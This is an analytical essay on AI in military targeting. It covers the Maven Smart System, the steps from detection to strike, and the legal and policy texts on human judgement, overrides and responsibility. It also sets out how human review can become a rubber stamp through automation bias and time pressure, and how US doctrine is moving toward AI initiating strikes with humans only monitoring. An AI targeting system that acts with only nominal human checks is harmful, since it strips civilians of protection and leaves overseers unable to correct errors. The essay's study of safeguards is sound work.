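# Human judgement, overrides and responsibility as safeguards for AI in military targeting

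## How a target passes from detection to strike, and where AI and the three safeguards enter

The targeting chain is the sequence of steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance data, pick out possible targets, rank them and, with some weapons, attack them. Software can now do part of the work at almost every step, often far faster than the staffs who used to do it by hand. Governments, military lawyers and campaigners who want to keep people in charge of the chain commonly propose three safeguards: human judgement at critical moments, a working override, and clear lines of responsibility.

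AI enters the chain through decision-support systems and autonomous weapons. A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions to people, who decide. An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The person who activates it may not know which target it will strike, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A remotely operated drone can be neither, since its operator may make every decision about targets and force. Most of the diplomacy has concerned autonomous weapons, but the Maven Smart System, which drew the most attention in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, is a decision-support system.

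### What the Maven Smart System does

Maven is built by the data company Palantir and grew out of a project that the Pentagon founded in 2017. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), is the fullest public description and draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents. According to the paper, the software gathers drone video, radar imagery, signals intelligence and documents into a single map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed its version from 179 data sources in 2024, and the number has since grown.

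Computer-vision models search live imagery and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a potential target. Analysts review and validate the labels. On the same screen, a user can select a boxed target, and a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could reach it. The user can compare these by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike, and watch the result. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, let users ask questions about the data in plain language and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude has been used for this, but the company and the Pentagon came into dispute in 2026 when Anthropic refused to drop its contractual limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons.

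The saving in labour is large. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. CSIS also says that Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it gives no error rates to support this claim about quality, and the staffing comparison doesn't measure errors.

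### A building and a truck

Forces divide and name the steps differently, but most targeting chains include detection, identification, nomination, vetting, legal review, approval, weapon release and assessment. Planners can work for weeks on a building that intelligence officers believe to be a command post. US doctrine calls this deliberate targeting. A truck that carries a missile launcher and will drive off within minutes calls for dynamic targeting, in which a small cell runs through the same steps while the target is still in view.

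A satellite image, an intercepted call or an informant may first reveal the building. A vision model spots the truck in drone video and draws a box around it. AI contributes most at this step because no staff could watch all the footage. The technology chief of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of its imagery. An analyst can still catch a wrong box later, but if the model misses something, such as a family sheltering beside the truck, no one may ever notice it.

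Identification establishes what the object is and who uses it. A vision model labels an object by its resemblance to the images it was trained on. The label can be good evidence for the truck, provided that operators also keep the truck in sight and don't confuse it with another on the road. Because a command post and a clinic can have identical roofs, the label is poor evidence for the building, but software can also line up intercepts, vehicle movements and images from different dates for an analyst to interpret.

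A target nomination is a proposal, by a person or a system, to consider an object or person for attack. For the building, it is a file with coordinates, imagery and a reason for striking, while for the truck it may be one click. Software can draft nominations and also rank them. The ranking itself matters because a staff with a thousand nominations and a day to handle them will start at the top of the list.

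The next step is target vetting, which checks that the intelligence behind the nomination is accurate. Analysts ask how old the pictures are, whether two reports come from separate sources, and whether the building has changed hands. The last question is the hardest for fixed targets, which can stay on a list for years. In the Iran war, a strike hit a school at Minab that stood beside a naval base. AI could help with vetting too. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, mentions targeting experts who want an automated comparison with public sources such as Google Maps, so that a person can review any anomalies. For the truck, vetting is only a second look at the video and perhaps a call to another unit.

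In the legal review, a military lawyer advises whether the target is lawful and whether the civilian harm that planners expect is acceptable. Software can model the blast and estimate how many people are inside the building at a given hour. There is seldom time for a new legal opinion on the truck, so the cell applies rules that lawyers cleared earlier or asks a lawyer in the room.

A commander with authority over that type of target, or an officer to whom the commander has delegated it, must approve the strike. AI influences this step through the options it presents to them. Weapon release may come days later for the building, and someone then has to check that nothing has changed, while for the truck it follows in seconds. Every attack has a last moment at which someone can cancel it. For a bomb that flies to fixed coordinates, that moment comes at about the time of release, but a crew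 that still has a data link to its missile may be able to divert it in flight.

An autonomous weapon would change the truck's chain much more than the building's. A crew could launch a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack, and set it to hit any missile launcher in a valley. The weapon itself then carries out identification, selection and release. People do the vetting, legal review and approval beforehand, for a type of target in an area, without seeing this particular truck.

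The last step is assessment. Sensors capture the site again, models compare images from before and after the strike, and analysts judge whether it worked and whom it harmed. Mistakes at this step affect later targeting. If nobody records that the "command post" held civilians, analysts will still treat the reports that led to the strike as reliable.

A critical moment is a step at which a choice can cause serious harm and a later step is unlikely to correct it. For the building, one such moment is vetting, which may be the last thorough check anyone makes because the commander and the pilot will both rely on it. For the truck, the critical moments are mainly identification and release, because everything between them happens in a hurry.

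### How much Maven did on the first day in Iran

US Central Command said its forces struck 1,000 targets on the opening day of the war, according to Vision of Humanity. That averages one target every 86 seconds, although many teams would have worked in parallel. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

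Maven's role in this is harder to establish. CSIS writes that the military used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day, ten times what had been possible before. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet relaying the Washington Post, attributes more to the software, reporting that Maven and Claude together suggested targets, issued coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* reports that Maven produced over 1,000 strike options, which is different from 1,000 targets struck because staff can reject an option. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how the system performed, and Al-Monitor (2026) says only that it is fair to assume Maven played a central role.

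These accounts do not separate the targets that Maven first proposed from those that planners had listed before the war and then processed in Maven. The second group could be large on an opening day, when forces mostly hit fixed sites. The accounts also do not give the number of nominations that reviewers rejected, which would be the most useful figure for judging the human checks. The evidence supports the claim that US forces fought at very high speed using Maven in the targeting process, but not the stronger claim that Maven chose the targets.

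### In, on and out of the loop

Officials use three phrases to describe the human's role in such arrangements. With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until a person acts, as when an operator looks at the boxed truck and orders the strike. With a human on the loop, the system attacks on its own while a person watches and can stop it. A defensive gun, for example, will fire at an incoming missile unless its operator intervenes. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises the individual attack after activation, as with the munition over the valley.

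The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. A homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen ship is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance. A weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator is supervising it and could stop it.

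Phrases such as "in the loop" describe who has to act, and very little else. An officer with a minute and a yellow box on a screen is as much in the loop as one with a week and the full file. The officer with a minute may approve whatever appears, especially since people tend to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it (automation bias). The phrases also describe the last step of the chain best. A person can be in the loop at weapon release even though software has already selected, with nobody watching, which of ten thousand objects to show.

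US doctrine is moving along this scale. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine without publishing it. Bloomberg saw the text and reported, in a story carried by NDTV, that a new chapter describes current practice as "human in the loop" and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. The chapter also says that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. Elsewhere the document cautions against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing whatever tool they use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That assurance is consistent with the new chapter if it covers only current practice, but then it would stop applying once the envisioned systems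 are in use, and nobody has announced when that will be.

### The legal rules that apply to every strike

The same law of armed conflict applies when software recommends the target. Its central text on attacks is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and three of the protocol's rules matter most.

The principle of distinction, in Article 48, requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct operations only against the military ones. Article 51 protects civilians from direct attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. An object is military only if it contributes to the fighting and destroying it would bring an advantage, so a barracks that has become a school is a civilian object even if it looks the same from above.

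The proportionality rule, also in Article 51, forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. A model can estimate that nine people are in the building at noon and two at midnight. But the advantage of destroying this command post this week depends on the commander's plan, and a person has to answer for the judgement of how many lives it is worth.

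Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and refrain from disproportionate attacks. An attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, and AI can make checks more or less practicable. Faster data handling could leave more time for checking, and a check that takes seconds is hard to call infeasible. But a commander who uses the time saved to strike more targets has no more time to check each one.

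The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Iran is not a party either. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, regards all three rules as customary law that binds every state. American military manuals contain versions of each rule.

### The three safeguards and their two conditions

Human judgement means that a person with the relevant authority weighs the evidence at a critical moment and makes the choice. Article 57's duty to verify provides a legal basis for this. An override is a person's practical ability to reject, stop or change what a system recommends or does. People need an ability like this to fulfil the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. A line of responsibility is a recorded link between a decision, the person with authority over it and the body that person answers to.

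All three safeguards depend on properties of the AI output and of the action that follows. One such property is reviewability, which means that someone else can check the output's sources, age and reasoning. Suppose a commander receives coordinates, a label reading "command post", a confidence score of 0.9 and a rank of 14. She has no grounds for accepting or refusing this output. If she can also see that the newest image is three years old and that the two supporting reports quote the same informant, she can use those facts to judge whether to accept it.

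Reversibility is the extent to which someone can still cancel an action or undo its effects. Nobody can undo a death, so in targeting it mostly means the chance to cancel, and an override is possible only while that chance remains. A stop button that works until release is very useful for the building, where hours may pass between approval and release, but almost useless for the truck. Reversibility also matters earlier in the chain. An analyst who withdraws a mistaken nomination achieves little if the coordinates have already gone to two other lists and a pilot's mission file.

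Responsibility depends on both properties. An investigator who wants to know why the building was on the list has to reconstruct what the commander saw, which requires a record of the output as it stood that day. It is also hard to blame an officer fairly for failing to prevent a strike if the warning signs did not reach her, or reached her too late to stop it. But the two properties are far from sufficient, because even a perfectly documented nomination does not protect anyone if the reviewer has no time to open the file.

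### Which texts ask for the safeguards, and with what force

Directive 3000.09 is the most detailed of the official texts. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The directive binds the Pentagon internally, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive its senior-level review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since required the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver within 30 days.

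In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but as of late November the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update, so the 2023 wording remains the latest public text. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". That is looser than an override, because corrective action can come after the strike.

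Four international texts cover military AI in general. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and other states have endorsed it. In December 2024, UN General Assembly Resolution 79/239 affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. REAIM, a series of intergovernmental summits on responsible military AI, produced a Call to Action in The Hague in 2023 and a more specific Blueprint for Action in Seoul in 2024.

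The remaining text is a draft by the chair of a group of governmental experts that has worked for years on elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons. The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The draft, from March 2026, covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. That month, the American delegation opposed the term "human control" and reportedly proposed "good faith human judgment and care", which other delegations rejected as too weak. The group later reached consensus on a set of elements but did not settle their legal nature.

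| Text | Human judgement | Override | Responsibility | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "Appropriate levels" over the use of force | Ability to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves | Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must act with care and within the law of war | Binding inside the US Department of Defense, which can rewrite it |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Training, so that users can make informed judgements in context | Ability to disengage or deactivate, as an example of a safeguard | Use within a responsible human chain of command | Political commitment, not binding |
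| Resolution 79/239 (2024) | No operational requirement | None | Existing international law | Recommendation, not binding |
| REAIM Blueprint (2024) | Appropriate human involvement, including judgement and control over force | General safeguards against malfunction | Stays with humans, never passes to machines | Not binding |
| CCW drafts (to 2026) | Wording in dispute between "control" and "judgment" | Limits on targets, duration, area and scale | A separate heading in the talks | None yet |

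The CCW's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate"; a majority wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a significant achievement. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had voted in a General Assembly committee a month earlier in favour of negotiating an instrument.

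Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so it does not cover Maven, which is software that recommends targets to people. The CCW drafts have the same limit. The Political Declaration, the resolution and the REAIM documents do cover decision support, but they do not legally bind any state. The remaining rules and guidance for a system like Maven are the general law of armed conflict, the unpublished targeting doctrine, the June memorandum and the Pentagon's own guidance on responsible AI.

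That guidance is a 2021 memo with six tenets, which call for real-time monitoring, among other things. The Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically, and published the results in October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, and that some projects were at an early stage. But four of the 10 officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Ten projects are too few to generalise from. The official who directed the review said that the guidance is a memo and not a department instruction.

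## Choosing which decisions a person must make

None of these texts names the decisions in the targeting chain that a person must make, so whoever designs or audits a chain has to identify them. Putting a person at every step would not work, because a force that strikes 340 targets a day makes thousands of small choices, and people who must confirm all of them will probably confirm most without checking them. The designer has to find the choices where a mistake could kill someone and nobody later in the chain would notice it.

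### Finding the critical moments

The procedure starts with a list of every choice that affects whom or what the force attacks, including settings that someone fixed months before the operation. For each choice, the designer asks:

1. How grave would an error be? The answer should describe the worst plausible result, such as a strike on an occupied school, and not the usual one.
2. Would a later step catch the error? The designer has to name that step and say what the person there will see that the earlier person did not. A second look at the same picture rarely counts.
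3. Does the choice need a value judgement? It probably does if two well-informed people could agree on every fact and still choose differently.
4. May the facts have changed since someone last checked them?

A choice is a critical moment if an error would be grave and later steps would probably miss it. The other two answers determine what the person has to do there. If the choice depends on values, a person has to make it, and software can only supply estimates. If the choice is purely factual, software can decide first and a person can check its decision. If the facts may have changed, someone has to check them again shortly before the attack, however careful the original decision was.

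Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, propose a simpler scheme for AI in general. Software handles low-risk tasks alone, proposes decisions under supervision when the risk is moderate, and only supports people when the risk is high. In targeting, this scheme sorts very little, because nearly every task is high-risk. It also reserves the "ultimate determination" for people, which draws attention to the end of the chain. The procedure above gives a different picture:

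| Choice | Worst plausible error | Would a later step catch it? | Value judgement? | Can the facts change? | Critical moment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning an aircraft's fuel and route | Failed mission | Usually, the crew would | Hardly | Yes | No |
| Setting a confidence threshold | Hundreds of wrong nominations | Only if reviewers have time and other sources | Yes | Yes, with terrain and enemy tactics | Yes |
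| Adding a name to a target list | Death of the wrong person | Seldom | Partly | Yes, within weeks | Yes |
| Fixing acceptable civilian harm | Excessive deaths across many strikes | No, later steps apply the figure | Yes | Yes, as the campaign changes | Yes |
| Vetting a building | Strike on a school or clinic | Seldom | Little | Yes, over years | Yes |
| Final approval | Unlawful strike | Only at release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
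| Weapon release | Death of people who have just arrived | Only if someone can still divert the weapon | Sometimes | Within seconds | Yes |

Final approval is critical, but it should not be the only point at which people exercise judgement. An essay in War on the Rocks describes a "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander sees. Sometimes the approver also has no time to deliberate. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) gives the example of C-RAM, a US Army gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but has so little time that a former operator described the job as just pressing the button that authorises the weapon. Any real judgement about what C-RAM may fire at has to come earlier.

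### Three choices made long before the strike

Once a man's name is on a target list, later staff look for his house and phone and have little reason to ask again whether he is a fighter. The pilot can't correct a mistake either, because nothing visible from the air shows that the man once lent his phone to a cousin in a militia. A larger number of targets makes this problem worse. According to Arab News, Israeli analysts reportedly went from about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day once they had AI tools for the war in Gaza. One of the tools, Lavender, reportedly generated vast target lists that people checked only cursorily. If that report is accurate, the decisive judgement about many of the people on those lists was made when they were listed.

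A confidence threshold looks like a technical setting. It is the score above which the software shows an object to analysts as a possible target. Suppose that the scores are well calibrated, so that 80 per cent of the objects with a score of 0.8 really are missile launchers. Let *W* be the harm of nominating something that is not a launcher, and *M* the harm of missing one that is. For an object with score *p*, nomination does less expected harm than silence when

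(1 − *p*) × *W* < *p* × *M*, which is the same as *p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

A threshold of 0.9 therefore makes sense for someone who thinks a wrong nomination is nine times as bad as a missed launcher. At 0.75 the ratio is three to one. An engineer who lowers the setting from 0.9 to 0.75 because the map looks empty has changed how the army weighs the two errors, perhaps without knowing it.

The formula also shows that the right threshold depends on how well analysts review nominations. If they reject nearly every wrong nomination, *W* is small and a low threshold is reasonable, but if they approve whatever appears, *W* is close to the harm of a wrongful strike. A commander who cuts the review time from ten minutes to one should therefore also raise the threshold, which will happen only if someone is responsible for considering the two decisions together.

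The third choice is the level of civilian harm that a headquarters will accept for a type of target. Suppose it lets junior commanders approve strikes when the estimated number of civilian deaths is below a set limit. Everyone later in the chain then compares an estimate with that limit. An officer who approves a strike within the limit may reasonably believe that somebody has already weighed the civilian harm against the military advantage. But the headquarters did so weeks earlier, without considering the particular building and families at risk.

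Some critical moments occur when the equipment is designed. DiNapoli recounts the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with a tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering had made the crew's errors more likely. Nobody on the bridge could have changed that design that night. For the same reason, the layout of an approval screen and the option it preselects belong on the designer's list.

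### Proportionality compares unlike things

The procedure leaves value judgements to people. The usual justification starts with the proportionality rule, which requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage even though the two have no common unit. DiNapoli quotes the British Air Chief Marshal Brian Burridge, who wrote that "the human at the end of the delivery chain" is expected under the law to make the last assessment.

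An essay in War on the Rocks describes a case that is difficult to weigh. A commander responsible for scores of coalition deaths is in a compound in a crowded district. Intelligence officers have positively identified him, and the estimated civilian harm is within the limits. But the compound is close to a site of great cultural importance, and he is talking to a faction that is exploring a ceasefire through a back channel. He then prepares to leave for an unknown destination. In British doctrine, a legal adviser answers whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser answers whether it should. The essay concludes that no algorithm can settle whether it should. Much of the difficulty is political and lies outside the proportionality rule, so a targeting chain that automated only the legal test would miss it.

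The best reply is that people have no common unit either. Two commanders with the same file may decide differently, and the same commander may decide differently after a night without sleep. Software could at least apply the same weighting to every strike, and civilians have reason to prefer a consistent rule to a decision that depends on the mood of the officer on duty.

This reply is right about consistency, but somebody still has to choose the exchange rate. If engineers train the software on past decisions, it will reproduce the rate earlier commanders used, including their mistakes. A person does the weighing either way, but with automation that person does it earlier, for many strikes at once, and without knowing about the back channel.

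Britain's delegate at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons argued that Article 57 requires judgements about expected effects and anticipated advantage, according to an unofficial automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The law assesses an attack by what the attacker could foresee, so it presupposes that someone considered the likely effects beforehand. The expert group's draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), similarly says that the law of armed conflict places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines".

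So the proportionality argument supports leaving the estimates to software and the weighing to a commander, and sending any case the general figure doesn't cover back to a person. It doesn't prove that software would weigh badly. Software can also help find those exceptions. War on the Rocks suggests using AI as a live "red team" that challenges each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds before the commander decides.

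### Context

Ramos (2026), a former platoon leader in the US Army Rangers, argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* that autonomous weapons cannot judge context on a street in a city at war, though he accepts that they may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little for a sensor to confuse. A child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers infer which from behaviour and social cues, while software, in his view, compares pixels with learned patterns. A News reported that the UN human rights office also doubts whether machines can make the complex assessments that the law requires.

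The strongest reply comes from Ramos's own story. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong position and wounded two Rangers. He had experience, context and good soldiers, and everything he heard agreed. Ramos says that software which fused the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he still wants a person to make the decision, with the machine informing it.

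Ramos offers no comparison of error rates, and his claim that AI "structurally" cannot do this work is hard to rely on when the abilities of AI systems change from month to month. A stronger version of the argument is that a person may know things the software has no record of, such as that a truce began an hour ago or that a school moved into the barracks last month. That advantage disappears if the person sees only what the software displays. Context is therefore a reason to reserve a decision for someone who has a separate source of information.

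Human judgement also matters more for some targets than for others. The ICRC said at the Geneva talks that autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military by their nature. A tank remains a military object, but a house that is a target only because fighters are using it becomes a civilian object again when they leave, and a weapon launched an hour earlier may not detect the change.

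### Dignity and the more accurate machine

The argument from dignity would apply even if a machine never made a mistake. On this view, a person deserves, at the very least, to have another person consider whether to kill him and take responsibility for the decision. DiNapoli cites the philosopher Peter Asaro, who holds that the critical moral question is whether a machine ought to make life-and-death decisions at all. DiNapoli also cites the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who distinguish nine roles that a human can play in an automated decision. These include a corrective role, which is to catch errors, and a dignitary role, which is to protect the dignity of the people the decision affects. A person would still belong in the dignitary role even if no error ever got through.

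The best reply to the dignity objection is that a more accurate machine would wrongly kill fewer people. Suppose, with invented figures, that unaided staff wrongly strike 5 targets in every 100 and a machine wrongly strikes 2. Anyone who insists on the staff for the sake of dignity accepts three more wrongful strikes per hundred, and the families of those killed would probably not feel that the army had shown them more respect. Russia's delegate made a more general claim of this kind, that autonomous weapons offer big advantages for complying with the law of armed conflict, according to the transcript of the preparatory committee for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A second reply is that armies have long killed people without considering them as individuals, as when a gunner shells a ridge knowing nothing about the people on it.

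The accuracy reply is strong, but it only compares a machine alone with people alone. A third option is to have the machine propose targets and let a person do nothing but refuse them. The person can then prevent wrongful strikes but cannot add any. Under this arrangement, dignity and accuracy conflict only where refusing or delaying a strike harms other people, for instance because a real launcher escapes and fires on a town. This is a serious problem when seconds count, but it is much rarer than the original comparison implies.

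The number of strikes also matters, not only the error rate. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, told Arab News that AI can obscure people's feeling of responsibility for mistakes and so lead to a "greater willingness to use force". If the machine in the example carried out 500 strikes where the staff would have carried out 100, it would wrongly strike 10 targets instead of 5, despite its lower error rate. Nobody has published the figures needed to make this comparison for a real system.

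The comparison with artillery weakens the dignity argument when the attacker aims at an object, such as a ship, radar or launcher. The argument is strongest when software uses data about a person to single him out. The ICRC (2026) draws a similar line, asking for a ban on autonomous weapons that target humans directly. The ethical case has lost ground in diplomacy, though. The 2025 draft called for "due regard for ethical considerations", but states removed the reference in September 2026, as Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports.

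According to Asaro, a legitimate decision to kill needs a trained, well-informed person who is accountable for it and has enough time to deliberate. An officer who approves a name every few seconds doesn't meet that standard, so defenders of dignity have to accept that their argument gives no reason to keep such an officer in the decision chain.

### Petrov and the Vincennes

Two Cold War incidents are often cited in this debate, usually separately. In one, on 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, refused to report the alert as a confirmed strike. According to Arab News, he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the false alert.

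On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the aircraft correctly and showed it climbing, but members of the crew took it for an F-14 fighter and told the captain that it was descending towards them. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings. The captain fired about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people aboard Iran Air Flight 655. The US Navy's investigation attributed the misreading to stress and to the crew interpreting what they saw to fit the attack they expected. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had followed the same aircraft and concluded that it was no threat.

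People often cite Petrov for human judgement and the Vincennes against it, but the reasoning in the two cases is alike. Petrov and the Vincennes crew both trusted their own idea of what an attack would look like over what the instruments showed, and only Petrov's idea was right. Following the rule "trust your judgement over the machine" would perhaps have saved the world in Petrov's case, but it is roughly what went wrong on the Vincennes.

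Their situations differed in ways a designer can use. Petrov was not under fire and could hold back his report without any apparent loss, while the captain believed that each minute of waiting brought a fighter closer to his ship. Both decisions also came at critical moments. Once the captain fired, nothing could save the airliner. Petrov's superiors could in principle have caught the false alarm, but he told the BBC that "nobody would have said a word against it" if he had passed it on. The popular claim that he prevented a nuclear war is plausible but unproven.

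The incidents show that a person can catch a machine's false alarm and that people can cause a catastrophe despite correct data. They don't show how often either happens. Both are famous because of how they ended, and few people remember the officers who accepted a correct alert or dismissed a false one without incident. Neither system resembled a modern one that ranks thousands of targets. But the examples of Petrov and the captain of the Sides suggest that the choice of officer matters a great deal, and Petrov thought so too: "They were lucky it was me on shift that night."

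### Three standards at one step

Officials and campaigners use several phrases for what a person must contribute at a critical moment. The differences between them are easiest to see at a single step, such as when an officer launches the loitering munition over the valley with instructions to hit any missile launcher it finds.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but sets no minimum, and the Pentagon itself decides which level is appropriate. An officer who uses a munition in a valley must judge that it suits the terrain, the enemy and the rules of engagement, but need not see the truck it strikes.

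The campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013, and Liu and Xu note that it has no universally accepted definition. Article 36 said that a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, with no other information, is not in meaningful control. Liu and Xu require that people understand the system, be able to intervene, and remain traceably responsible. To meet these conditions at the launch, the officer would have to know what the munition might mistake for a launcher and what else is in the valley, and he would need a way to call the munition back. Read strictly, the standard forbids this launch altogether, because Liu and Xu put autonomous weapons among the uses where a human makes the final decision. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, reads it far more loosely and believes that the Pentagon already applies it in a disjointed form.

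The expert group's draft of December 2025 uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures to go with it. Under these measures, a human assesses the legal obligations, and the force limits the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. The force can deactivate it in time "and/or" it has a mechanism such as self-destruction. Because of the "and/or", a timer could replace the officer's ability to stop the munition.

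| At the launch of the munition, must the officer... | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Meaningful human control | Context-appropriate human judgement and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| judge whether the attack is lawful? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| understand what it may wrongly attack? | As far as the Pentagon thinks appropriate | Yes | Yes, its limitations and likely effects |
| set limits on area, time and number of attacks? | The phrase does not settle it | Probably, to keep control real | Yes |
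| confirm each truck? | No | Only on a strict reading | No |
| be able to stop it afterwards? | A separate rule in the directive covers this | Yes | Yes, unless a self-destruct or similar mechanism replaces it |

In September 2026 the group changed its phrase to "control and human judgment" in its non-binding final text. Delegations fought over the word order. Israel argued that people could easily read the old phrase as a demand for ongoing human control while the weapon operates. Singapore objected to a related proposal that people remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation, because air defences may have only seconds to respond. Bangladesh worried that indirect control could become merely remote or procedural. The ICRC took a middle position, saying that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon but does require people to control its effects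 in a specific attack.

According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said before the text's adoption that the new phrase creates no new legal standard and does not demand constant direct control. The ICRC regards the measures as a minimum that applies to every autonomous weapon, while Canada does not see them as cumulative obligations. Human Rights Watch reports that the final text dropped predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Without these, the officer in the valley may have to judge the effects of a weapon whose behaviour nobody can explain to him.

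The standards diverge even more at an earlier step, when an analyst accepts a name that software has proposed for a target list. Neither the directive nor the Geneva text applies to this step, just as neither applies to Maven. DiNapoli wants meaningful human control to govern it as well, so the analyst would have to understand why the software proposed the name and be free to reject it. No rule currently obliges the Pentagon to adopt that standard.

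## Giving the decision-maker time, information and power to refuse

An analyst can have formal authority to reject a recommended name but be unable to do so in practice. Military Times reports that in September 2026 Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a human rights commission of the US Congress that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) warns that a person at the end of a largely automated process may be "ornamental rather than meaningful". The designers of the targeting process have to work out what a reviewer needs to reject a bad recommendation.

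### What makes an approval a judgement

An approval is a judgement only if the person who gave it could realistically have refused, given the same information. That requires enough time, evidence independent of the AI's recommendation, competence, and freedom to refuse without penalty.

The decision-maker needs enough time to open the file, notice a problem and follow it up. How much time that takes varies by target, because a radar in the desert raises fewer questions than a house in a city. A designer can estimate it by measuring how long good analysts take to spot known problems in typical files. Dividing the available hours by the number of targets gives only the time the schedule allows.

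Evidence is independent if it could have contradicted the recommendation. Suppose the software recommends a house as a target because of an intercepted call. An analyst who reads the same transcript will probably agree, whereas a recent photograph might show a clinic's sign over the door. The commission heard that in Kirkuk in 2004, the US Army squad leader Nick Ellison came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A vision model that labelled the scene "machine gun, firing" would have been correct, and an officer who saw only the label would have had no reason to hesitate.

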